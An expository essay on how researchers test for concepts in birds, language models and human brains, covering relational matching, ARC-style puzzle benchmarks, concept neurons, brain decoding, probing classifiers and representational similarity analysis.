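Relational matching to sample meets this requirement. The animal sees a sample pair and chooses between two other pairs made of new items. If the choices are BB and EF, the correct one is BB when the sample is AA and EF when the sample is CD. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the relation within a pair first-order and the relation between two pairs second-order. Since the correct pair shares no item with the sample, the animal cannot find it by looking for an item it has just seen.

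In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) gave this test to two hooded crows. They first taught the birds ordinary matching with single items and groups of items. The sample card lay between two choice cards, each covering a cup. If the crow uncovered the cup under the matching card, it could eat the mealworms inside. An opaque screen hid the crow and the experimenter from each other, so the crow could not pick up the sort of cue that had helped Clever Hans.

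The test introduced pairs of shapes for the first time. Each session had 36 trials in which the correct pair matched the sample physically in the relevant property, and only correct choices earned food. Another 12 relational trials were interspersed among these, in which the correct pair and the sample had only their relation in common. Both cups contained mealworms on the relational trials, so the crow could not learn the answer from the food or find it by smell. The crows had eight sessions with pairs that matched or differed in size, then eight for shape and eight for colour, which gave 96 relational trials for each property.

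In the first session with size, one crow was right on 9 of the 12 relational trials and the other on 11. Two birds that guessed would get a combined score of 20 or more out of 24 less than once in a thousand attempts. The scores did not rise significantly over the eight sessions, so the crows do not seem to have gradually learned the relation during the test. They could have learned it from the 36 rewarded trials, where choosing the physically identical pair also meant choosing the pair with the same relation.

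Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues, in *Analogical reasoning in amazons*, found similar results with two orange-winged amazon parrots. The parrots had needed 1,152 and 1,876 trials of ordinary matching before the test. The table shows how often each bird chose the relational match over 96 trials per property, where guessing would give 50 percent:

| Bird | Size | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crow | 73% | 74% | 61% |
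| Second crow | 76% | 77% | 72% |
| First parrot | 71% | 77% | 72% |
| Second parrot | 80% | 75% | 70% |

These are good scores for a task the birds had never practised, although they were wrong on roughly a quarter of the trials. The crows did about as well on relational trials as on trials with a physical match, so Smirnova and colleagues inferred that they relied mainly on relations even when a physical match was available. They thought the earlier matching had given the crows a broad concept of sameness. A later review by the same group, *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?*, proposes that success may depend on the kind of matching an animal has already learned. Both crows and both parrots had matched items by colour, shape and number, which could have encouraged them to look beyond any one property.

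### The variability objection

In 2008, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that no experiment had shown that animals reason about relations between relations as people do. They accepted that animals can perceive many relations, such as whether two things look alike. But they thought an animal could pass a relational matching test by choosing the display that was as varied as the sample. Measured as entropy, the variety is 0 for an identical pair and 1 bit for a non-identical pair, so AA goes with BB and CD with EF. The animal would compare two amounts of variety, as it might compare two levels of brightness, without representing SAME or DIFFERENT.

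Some support for this comes from *Discriminating the relation between relations*, in which Fagot, Wasserman and Young trained two baboons on relational matching with displays of 16 pictures. The baboons transferred the skill to samples made of new pictures, but experiments with fewer pictures and mixed displays again suggested that entropy played a key role. Two people who took the same tests behaved like the baboons in some ways but not in others. Fagot and colleagues suggested that detecting variety may underlie judgements of sameness in both species, and that people also use other processes.

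The crow and parrot results, which came after Penn and his colleagues' article, weaken one version of the objection because those birds succeeded with pairs, where the difference in entropy is only 1 bit, a quarter of the difference with 16 icons. But the results don't rule out the objection altogether. The pigeons failed with pairs because they were applying a standard they had learned from displays with entropies of 0 and 4 bits. A crow that saw a pair as the sample could compare its entropy directly with that of the two pairs on offer, and would only need to tell 0 bits from 1.

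Dymond and Stewart (2016) question the method in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*. They conclude that the limitations of one recent study leave it uncertain whether the animals were matching relations at all. In the crow experiment, the birds could have used symmetry as a cue, because two identical shapes side by side form a symmetrical picture. The researchers made this cue harder to use in the shape and colour tests by arranging the pairs diagonally, and the birds still did well. Dymond and Stewart also distinguish relational matching from analogy. Understanding that a puppy is to a dog as a kitten is to a cat requires identifying a particular relation, whereas the crows only had to tell identical pairs from non-identical ones.

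A better test would use displays that are equally varied but have different structures. The patterns ABA and ABB each contain two copies of one item and one of another, so both have an entropy of about 0.92 bits. An animal that measured only variety could not tell which of CDC and CDD matched the sample ABA. Success would show that the animal had registered the arrangement of the items, provided it could not have relied on symmetry. ABA is symmetrical and ABB is not, so adding asymmetrical patterns such as AABB and ABAB would help.

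Another way to avoid the objection is to ask an animal which property two things share. Irene Pepperberg trained a grey parrot, Alex, to use English words. When asked "What's same?" about a red block and a red key, he could answer "colour". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he could also report similarities and differences in shape and material. He needed more than an overall measure of variety to give these answers, because he had to find the relevant property. But this ability may have depended on his extensive training with words, so his success doesn't show that untrained parrots think in this way.

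A 2025 experiment with two carrion crows also produced a result that variety cannot explain. Philipp Schmidbauer, Andreas Nieder and a colleague trained the crows to peck the odd one out of six shapes on a screen, starting with easy cases, such as one shape that was completely different from the others. They then showed the crows six quadrilaterals, one of which had a corner out of place. The crows found the odd shape more easily among regular figures, such as squares, than among irregular ones. Every display had five shapes of one kind and one exception, so all the displays were equally varied as measured by entropy.

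In an earlier experiment, baboons learned a similar odd-one-out task but did not benefit from geometric regularity as people did. The crows' result suggests that humans are not the only species sensitive to regularity, but it does not show that crows have concepts such as RIGHT ANGLE or PARALLEL. A visual system that responds strongly to symmetry could make a distorted square stand out without representing either property. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare how crows respond to figures that are equally symmetrical but differ in their right angles, or test whether crows trained to choose right angles in quadrilaterals also choose them in triangles.

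## Testing language models by their answers

A chatbot can answer a thousand questions about trees in an afternoon, in full sentences, while the parrots in the relational matching experiment needed more than a thousand practice trials before they could take the test. But the chatbot's answers are weaker evidence that it has the concept than a person's would be, because its training text contains many people's definitions and examples of trees, and a correct answer may only repeat them.

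Language models do more than look up their answers. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorise some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity for this and also write things that appear nowhere in their training text. A more serious worry is that they succeed only on questions that resemble their training text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider and reject the theory that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain everything these models do. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes the narrower claim that patterns of cause and effect in the training text are often sufficient to imitate human causal reasoning.

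In a well-known language test, a tree has fallen on a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The solver must say whether "it" means the tree or the roof. A model can choose correctly from word associations alone, without the knowledge of trees and roofs that the question seems to require. As Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* explains, people write far more often about repairing roofs than about repairing trees.

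A related problem is training-data contamination, in which the test questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training text. Researchers testing a pigeon can photograph new trees, but those testing a chatbot rarely know what is in its trillions of words of training text. One solution is to train a small model on text the researcher controls. Millière and Buckner describe models that had seen only sentences in which the verb came right after its subject. The models still made the verb agree with the subject when many words separated them, so they had learned something more general than the examples. Few researchers can train a large chatbot from scratch, so most try to write questions that a model can't answer from remembered text.

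### Defining a concept and then using it

One approach is to ask a model to define a concept and then to use it. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem in that scheme, and then correctly classified its own words as not rhyming.

Their argument begins with exams, which test a person's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong, so asking for the definition is enough to expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues represent an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, with *f*\* as the correct one. A "keystone"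 is a minimal set of questions S such that, for any interpretation *f* a person might have:

if *f*(x) = *f*\*(x) for every x in S, then *f* = *f*\*

If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it might answer every question in S correctly and still misapply the concept.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then set three kinds of task:

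| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a partly hidden haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the first rate so that guessing would score 1, which makes it look worse than it is. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three rates, although only the first needed it. The post makes a better point when it notes that the study has no human comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people who can define the sunk cost fallacy fail to spot it in a story.

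This gap matters because the argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. But people can recite definitions they learned at school without being able to apply them, and Mancoridis and colleagues concede that a student who states the quadratic formula may not understand it. They therefore tried also requiring some correct classifications, but models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further questions. Their standard was severe, since a model had to answer ten more questions correctly to count as understanding the concept. A model that was right 95 percent of the time would miss at least one of the ten in 40 percent of attempts.

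They also checked whether the models gave consistent answers. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and was then asked in a separate conversation whether what it had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, but o3-mini, a newer reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), did so in fewer than 2 percent of cases. All of these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

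The gap between knowing something and using it also appears when models reason about people's minds. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what a character knows with questions that require using that knowledge. For example, one question might be whether a shopper knows that the milk in a sealed carton has gone off, and the next whether he will buy it. On one set of stories, a Llama model was right about the mental state 99.4 percent of the time but answered only 27.5 percent of the applied questions correctly. On another set, the gaps were under 9 percentage points, and on a third, one model did better on the applied questions. Different prompts or other interventions closed part of the gap, so some of the failures were not due to a lack of ability.

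Familiar wording can also hide a mistake in a definition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes tests in which models judged subtly altered definitions of technical terms. Every model accepted 69 of the false ones. In some cases, a reasoning model described the problem in its written steps and accepted the definition anyway. Some of these errors are less serious than others. One altered definition described a standby component that starts up after a failure but left out that the failure must be in the main component, which many human readers would assume.

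### Many puzzles about one idea

Another design tests a single idea with many different items, so that a shortcut that works for one item is unlikely to work for all of them. The best-known example is based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids, each paired with a transformed version. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

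*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced simpler puzzles grouped under 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle. One "inside and outside" puzzle might involve recolouring the shapes in a box, and another deleting them. In 2023, people did far better than any machine. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) still found a large gap between people and GPT-4, and the version that could see images did worse than the text-only one.

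The gap soon closed, at least for puzzles in text form. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the 480 test grids to three reasoning models as rows of numbers, each standing for a colour. OpenAI's o3 solved up to 77 percent, compared with 73 percent for people who saw the puzzles as pictures.

The original puzzles had been online since 2023, so the models may have seen them in training. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 100 new puzzles per concept, each with ten test grids. The eight reasoning models they tested averaged 54 percent on the old puzzles and 31 percent on the new ones. Earlier exposure to the old puzzles might explain the difference, but the new puzzles may also be harder. The counting puzzles, for example, now require the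 solver to draw the count as stripes over the original grid instead of as a separate bar.

Testing each puzzle on ten grids also shows how consistently a model applies a rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 percent of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. If it had the same independent chance of solving every grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1 percent of the puzzles (0.63¹⁰), so it had evidently found a reliable rule for some of them. For many others, it may have found a rule that worked only on certain grids, or found the right rule but sometimes misapplied it.

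### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid does not show which rule produced it. Beger and colleagues therefore asked the models to state their rules, and compared them with the rules the puzzle designers intended. In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of colours and has to give the one in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the colours that occurred least often, put their code numbers in order and take the second smallest. This rule fitted every example and gave the correct answer, but it did not depend on which colour was in the middle.

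About 27 percent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was similar for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 19 percent for Claude. For people it was about 7 percent, or 9 percent excluding the many human rules that were too unclear to classify. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people saw colours and had no code numbers to exploit. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would take the same shortcuts. They reply that they are challenging the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction, which their results do undermine.

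The models' stated rules are a kind of verbal report. They matched the grids the models produced in over 90 percent of cases, so they were probably related to the answers. But a rule can fit an answer without having produced it, just as a shopper's reason can fit a choice that depended on the item's position. When the researchers ran a subset of the puzzles three times, each model's rule received the same classification in all three runs only a little over half the time. A stronger test would use new grids on which the stated rule and the intended one give different answers, and see which rule the model followed.

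### Changing the surface of a problem

If a model has grasped the structure of a problem, it should still answer correctly when the problem changes in ways that don't affect that structure. Beger and colleagues tested this on two sets of ARC puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 (the new name for the original set) and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each code number with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark, but kept the rules of the puzzles the same.

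Over two runs on ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 scored 77 and 81 percent when the colours were coded as numbers, but 63 and 67 percent when they were coded as symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its scores fell from about 23 percent to 17 and 13 percent. Beger and colleagues take this to show that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual code. Alternatively, rows of punctuation marks may be harder for a model to read, since it may split them into tokens differently. Shuffling the numbers among the colours would help to separate these explanations, because the code would be new but the model would still be reading digits. On either explanation, the model kept most of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 when the code changed.

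Scores on ARC puzzles have risen steeply. Beger and colleagues report that the best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54 percent of its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and that an early version of o3 then solved 88 percent of a different set. This is strong evidence that language models can solve such puzzles. But a score counts only correct grids, so it doesn't show whether a model used the intended rule, a pattern in the code numbers or some other procedure that happened to work on the test grid.

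A high score can also come from practice on one narrow task. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network only on their own puzzles, with 24 examples of each. It then solved 77 percent of the test grids, more than any of the reasoning models, the best of which was over a thousand times its size. The network had learned a separate vector for every puzzle, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a puzzle it had never practised.

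### Comparing models' similarity judgements with people's

Researchers can test whether a model organises things as people do, instead of scoring its answers as right or wrong. In 2025, Changde Du and his colleagues tested language models, including some that also process images, on the odd-one-out task that Hebart's group had used with people. They collected 4.7 million choices about the same 1,854 objects and reduced them to 66 dimensions that people could interpret.

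In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model example descriptions paired with the right words, then asked it for the word that matched a new description. For example, it might have to supply "moon" for a description of Earth's natural satellite. The model gave the exact word 80 percent of the time with one example pair and 89 percent of the time with 24.

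The researchers tested whether the model was just copying from the prompt by showing it a description with a false label, such as a random string of letters, and then asking it to complete the same description. When that was the only example, the model repeated the false label. As they added correctly labeled descriptions of other things, it switched to the right word. The model was therefore using the other examples to infer what kind of answer the task required. It could still have gotten the word itself from the many dictionaries in its training text.

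Xu and colleagues also compared the activations that the model computed for different descriptions, and used the comparisons to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing and 43 percent for an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. No method could reach 100 percent, because people disagree with each other. The people had chosen among pictures, whereas the model had learned only from text.

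These results show that text contains much of the structure of human similarity judgements, and that a model can extract it without explicit guidance. They are weaker evidence that the model has human concepts. A thesaurus also places strawberries closer to bananas than to fire engines, because it records the judgements of the people who compiled it. Xu and colleagues found that models organised more like their Llama model also did better on tests of language and reasoning. But larger models trained on more text tend to have both the similar organisation and the better scores, so the organisation may not cause the better reasoning. The degree of resemblance also depends on the human data. The sketches that Pera and colleagues studied barely matched similarities based on text.

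### Failures caused by the test

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (an underlying ability) from performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). When a model gets a ConceptARC answer right by using an unintended rule, its performance overstates its competence. Performance can also understate competence, as when a student who knows the answer can't read the examiner's handwriting.

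When Beger and colleagues presented the puzzles as images, o3's score fell to 29 percent, even with programming tools. Yet it stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the test grids. Gemini got only 6 percent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 24 percent. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or misplaced a shape, so many of their failures came from poor vision rather than failing to find the rule.

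Even the answer format can affect a model's score. Claude's score on the text puzzles rose from 60 to 72.5 percent when the researchers accepted correct grids with stray brackets or commas. The models did worst on puzzles that involve removing stray cells from a pattern. These require copying out most of a large grid without a mistake, so someone who understood the pattern could still fail because of one copying error.

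Researchers can reduce these demands by choosing a simpler measure. Millière and Buckner describe a direct way to test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun would prefer "is". This test is more direct than asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical, which would also require it to understand the question.

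### Bias towards human methods

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that evaluations of language models suffer from anthropocentric bias, the habit of treating human ways of doing things as the standard. One form they describe is overlooking obstacles that affect models but not people, such as an awkward answer format. The other is denying that a model's method shows real competence just because people would use a different one.

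Some of the unintended rules on ConceptARC illustrate the second form. In a puzzle about insides, Gemini's rule selected the cells to change by whether they touched an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. This is a reasonable way to define "outside" and would work for boxes of any shape, though Beger and colleagues list it as a substitute for the concept of containment. In another puzzle, Claude's rule identified the bottom shape in a pile as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule fails if any other shape in the pile fills a smaller share.

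Beger and colleagues call both rules different from the intended one, but not incorrect. In judging whether a model has a concept at all, the difference between the two rules matters more than how far they are from human thinking. A rule that keeps working on new cases could support a concept, even an unfamiliar one. Human methods are the right standard only if the question is whether the model shares our concept. Mondorf and colleagues found signs that models may divide up the puzzles in their own way. The activations of Qwen3.5-27B grouped puzzles more by what the solver had to do, such as recolouring or moving shapes, than by headings such as "inside and outside".

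The bias can also be a double standard. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) calls it odd to fault reasoning models on problems that most people could not reason through without mistakes either. People got about a third of the "inside and outside" grids wrong on ConceptARC, but nobody concludes that they lack the concept INSIDE.

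## Reading concepts from neural activity

A correct answer doesn't show which rule produced it, so researchers also look for concepts in the brain activity or network activations that lead to the answer. The main difficulty is that a scientist with enough data can often find traces of a concept in a system that doesn't use them.

### Neurons that respond to one person

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Fine wires at the tips can pick up the activity of single neurons, which researchers record while the patients look at pictures. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that one of the first striking finds was a neuron that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes another that fired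 when the patient saw any of three pictures of Oprah Winfrey, read her name or heard it. A third responded to Halle Berry even when she was masked as Catwoman. A face and a written name look nothing alike, so these responses are hard to explain by appearance. Researchers call such neurons concept cells.

Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 units (signals from one neuron or a few neighbouring ones) in 17 patients. They showed each patient 100 to 150 pictures, six times each, and selected up to twelve that had produced a response. In later tests, 314 units responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. Only these 86 counted as concept cells, because the other 228 might have been responding to something about the picture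 itself.

The patients then learned a story built around the selected pictures and recalled its items in order. In the five seconds before each picture reappeared, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more if the item was the cell's preferred one. This is better evidence of a concept than a response to a visible picture, because nothing on the screen showed the item. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, found something similar. Of 61 concept neurons, 33 also fired after a short delay to a picture of something else, but only when the patient had to compare it with the neuron's preferred concept.

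The recordings don't support the "grandmother cell" idea, which holds that each concept has its own neuron, such as one that responds only to your grandmother. The Aniston neuron also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, and the Winfrey neuron responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron that responded to the smell of liquorice, a picture of it and the written word, but also to the smell of anise. A neuron that responds to one picture in 100 may also respond to many things the experimenters never showed. If the patient can recognise 10,000 people and objects and the same proportion holds, the neuron would respond to about 100 of them.

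Varied sets of pictures can also make a neuron seem more selective than it is, because a set with only one insect can't show whether the neuron responds to other insects, or how strongly. *Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* reports an experiment that used narrow categories, such as insects and clothes, with several pictures in each. Some units responded to several members of a category with different strengths.

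Some researchers have proposed that certain neurons in these regions respond to shared visual features rather than to concepts. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) reply that the study behind this proposal showed each picture only once and counted a response if firing rose two standard deviations above its usual level. If firing followed a bell curve, about two pictures in 100 would pass that test by chance. They add that the neurons took 438 milliseconds to respond, which is late for visual processing. Quian Quiroga has led much of the research on concept cells, so this is one side of the dispute. Even so, the features of a face can't easily explain the responses to written names.

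A person's concepts may not depend on these neurons. Surgeons removed the medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. He lost the ability to form new memories, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that he did about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge. Conceptual knowledge does deteriorate in semantic dementia, which damages an area further forward in the temporal lobe. Arruda and Quian Quiroga therefore see concept cells mainly as building blocks of memories of events. If they are right, the clearest single-neuron evidence of concepts comes from a region that people can lose while keeping most of the concepts they already have.

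### Decoding brain scans

Most research on human brains uses scanners, which don't require surgery. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. A scan cannot show a concept cell, because the voxel mixes the cell's activity with that of its neighbours, which usually respond to unrelated things. The scan can show differences in activity spread across many voxels.

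To find such differences, researchers train a pattern classifier. They might scan someone looking at pictures of shoes and chairs, give a computer program most of the scans with the correct labels, and test whether it can label the rest. In 2001, James Haxby and his colleagues used a simpler version, comparing the patterns from two halves of each person's scans. The pattern for a category in one half was more similar to the pattern for that category in the other half than to the patterns for other categories. This remained true when they ignored the voxels that responded most strongly to the category, so the information did not come only from one specialised spot.

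A successful classifier may have picked up something other than the category. If photographs of trees are greener than photographs of lampposts, the classifier could separate them by the brain's response to green. Researchers can exclude this by training the classifier on scans of a person viewing the pictures and testing it on scans of the same person reading the words "tree" and "lamppost". Researchers use similar transfer tests with animals.

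### Information that a system does not use

Even if the classifier has found the right property, the brain may not use the information in the same way. The classifier can combine signals from voxels in distant areas, and it learns from correct labels that the experimenter supplies. Perhaps no part of the brain receives all those signals or combines them as the classifier does.

The philosopher Cameron Yetman compares this to a paper map. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. An expert could work out facts about the ink from the map, but a driver uses only the streets. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that a system represents a feature if its internal state meets four conditions:

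- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system is able to use that information.
- Using it enables the system to behave towards the feature in a way that stays consistent when conditions change a little, whether or not that behaviour succeeds.
- The state helps to cause that behaviour.

He measures the information with the same quantity, entropy, that described variety in the pigeons' displays. If R is the internal state and z is the feature, the information R carries about z is the uncertainty about z minus the uncertainty that remains once R is known:

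I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Suppose half the pictures show trees, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If a decoder working from neural activity labels 90 percent of the trees and 90 percent of the other pictures correctly, its answer reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The activity must therefore carry at least 0.53 bits of information about whether the picture shows a tree. The result is the same whether or not the rest of the brain uses that information. A photograph stored on a camera also carries this information, since a good classifier can extract it, but the camera may only save the file.

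Yetman's conditions concern representation in general, and he leaves open whether a representation that meets them is a concept. Decoding shows that the first condition is met and can support the second. To show that the others are met, researchers have to alter the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

### Probes in neural networks

A probe applies the same idea to a neural network. It is a small classifier trained to recover a property from the network's activations. A researcher who wanted to know whether a layer of a language model distinguishes sentences about trees would take these steps:

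1. Collect sentences, some about trees and some about other things, and label each one.
2. Run the model on every sentence and save the activation at the chosen layer.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from most of the saved activations, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. Test the probe on the remaining activations.
5. Compare its accuracy with what it could have achieved without the model's help.

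The simplest common type is a linear probe. It multiplies each number h in the activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and predicts "tree" if the total is above zero:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

If a layer had only two units, training might give weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. An activation of (3, 1) would score 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, which means "tree", and an activation of (1, 2) would score 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which means "not tree". More powerful probes have one or more layers of their own between the activation and the answer, so they can learn more complicated relationships.

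The power of the probe matters because a powerful probe might compute something that the network never computes. Yetman compares the problem to a scavenger hunt. If someone very clever can follow a set of clues, that doesn't show that you can, but if a child can follow them, you probably can too. Likewise, a simple probe's success is better evidence that the network's later layers could use the information. Its failure is much weaker evidence that they couldn't. In Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, a linear probe failed to find the black and white pieces, but another succeeded once researchers relabelled them "mine" and "yours".

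### Training a probe on arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe might contribute to its own accuracy. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language network, to assign each word one of 45 labels for types of noun, verb and other parts of speech. An accurate probe might have found grammatical information in the activations, or it might have learned which label goes with which word. For instance, a probe can label "walk" as a verb every time without any information about its role in the sentence.

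Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed. "Oak" might always count as a preposition and "maple" as a past-tense verb. The researcher then trains the same type of probe on the same activations with these labels. Since the labels have no connection with grammar, the probe can do well only by memorising them word by word. Subtracting its accuracy on this task from its accuracy on the real one gives its selectivity:

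selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

The table shows their results for a linear probe and for two probes with an extra layer of units.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Extra layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Extra layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 extra units scored very slightly higher than the linear one on the real labels. But it also learned nearly all the arbitrary labels, so it could have scored highly on the real ones largely by memorising words. The linear probe was less able to do this, although its 71.2 percent accuracy on the arbitrary labels is still high. Reducing the extra layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on the real labels, but by 12 points on the arbitrary ones.

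Selectivity compares a probe's accuracy on two tasks, so a selectivity of 26.0 doesn't mean that the network has 26 percent of the grammar. Measuring selectivity can change which part of a network looks most informative. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe that memorises.

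Other researchers soon questioned the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in the control task. The best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, so it may be a poor match for the task it is supposed to check. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that accuracy on random labels reflects only the power of the probe. If that were true, replacing the trained network with one whose weights are random would not change the accuracy. But the accuracy dropped substantially, so it also depends on how easily the probe can recognise each word from the activations.

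An alternative is to measure how much effort a probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) treats the correct labels as a message to someone who already has the activations, and counts the bits needed to send it. A label takes one bit to send if the probe assigns it a probability of 50 percent, but only 0.04 bits if the probability is 97 percent. In one version of the method, the probe must predict each batch of labels before training on it. A probe that has to memorise arbitrary labels makes many poor predictions at first, which lengthens the message even if the probe's final accuracy is high.

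Control tasks are still in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This inference is too strong, because the control rules out only one alternative explanation. A selective probe for trees might still be responding to plants in general, or to the topic of gardening.

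### Probes that find a related property

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann encountered this problem when they looked for a representation of truth. As Yetman describes, they trained probes on a Llama model's activations, using six sets of true and false statements. The probes distinguished true statements from false ones well, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance.

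A probe that had found nothing would be right about half the time, so a score below chance suggests that it has picked up some pattern. Suppose a probe has learned to recognise pairs that often occur together, such as Paris and France. It will correctly accept "Paris is in France", but it will also accept "Paris is not in France". It would be consistently wrong about negated statements because this pattern matches truth only in statements without negation.

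Yetman replies that an indirect signal can still be useful. Neurons in the first visual area of the brain respond to patterns of light on the retina, and the rest of the brain uses their activity to recognise objects. This is a good reason not to dismiss the probes' results, but it doesn't justify identifying the property they detected as truth. A researcher who wants to make that claim needs test items in which truth doesn't coincide with the properties that usually accompany it.

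### Comparing similarity structures

A probe can only test for a property that the researcher has specified. Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and his colleagues introduced in 2008, instead measures how similarly a system represents each pair of items in a set, then compares these similarities between two systems. This doesn't require matching voxels to units, so researchers can compare a brain scan with 5,000 voxels to a network layer with 4,000 units.

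Take three items: an oak, a maple and a lamppost. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the similarity that people report, and the second is the similarity of a model's activations:

| | Oak | Maple | Lamppost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 1 / 1 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
| Maple | 0.9 / 0.8 | 1 / 1 | 0.1 / 0.4 |
| Lamppost | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.4 | 1 / 1 |

The diagonal compares each item with itself, and the lower half repeats the upper half, so only three pairs carry information. People's values for them are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model's are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The correlation between the two lists is 0.99, even though the model's value for a lamppost and a tree is much higher than people's. Correlation doesn't reflect this difference because it depends on the pattern of values rather than their size.

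Three pairs are far too few, because two unrelated systems would rank them in the same order one time in six. Sixty items give 1,770 pairs, so a close match is much less likely to be luck. The match could still result from something as simple as color. A device that recorded only how green each picture was would also put the oak near the maple and far from the lamppost. To test for this, the researcher would need to add items such as a bare oak in winter and a green lamppost.

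A matching structure also doesn't determine what the representations are about. A system that represents salmon, trout and bicycle instead of oak, maple and lamppost could have the same table of similarities. The researcher knows which activation belongs to the oak only because they showed the system an oak. The same limit applies to Xu and colleagues' comparison of a Llama model's activations with people's odd-one-out choices.

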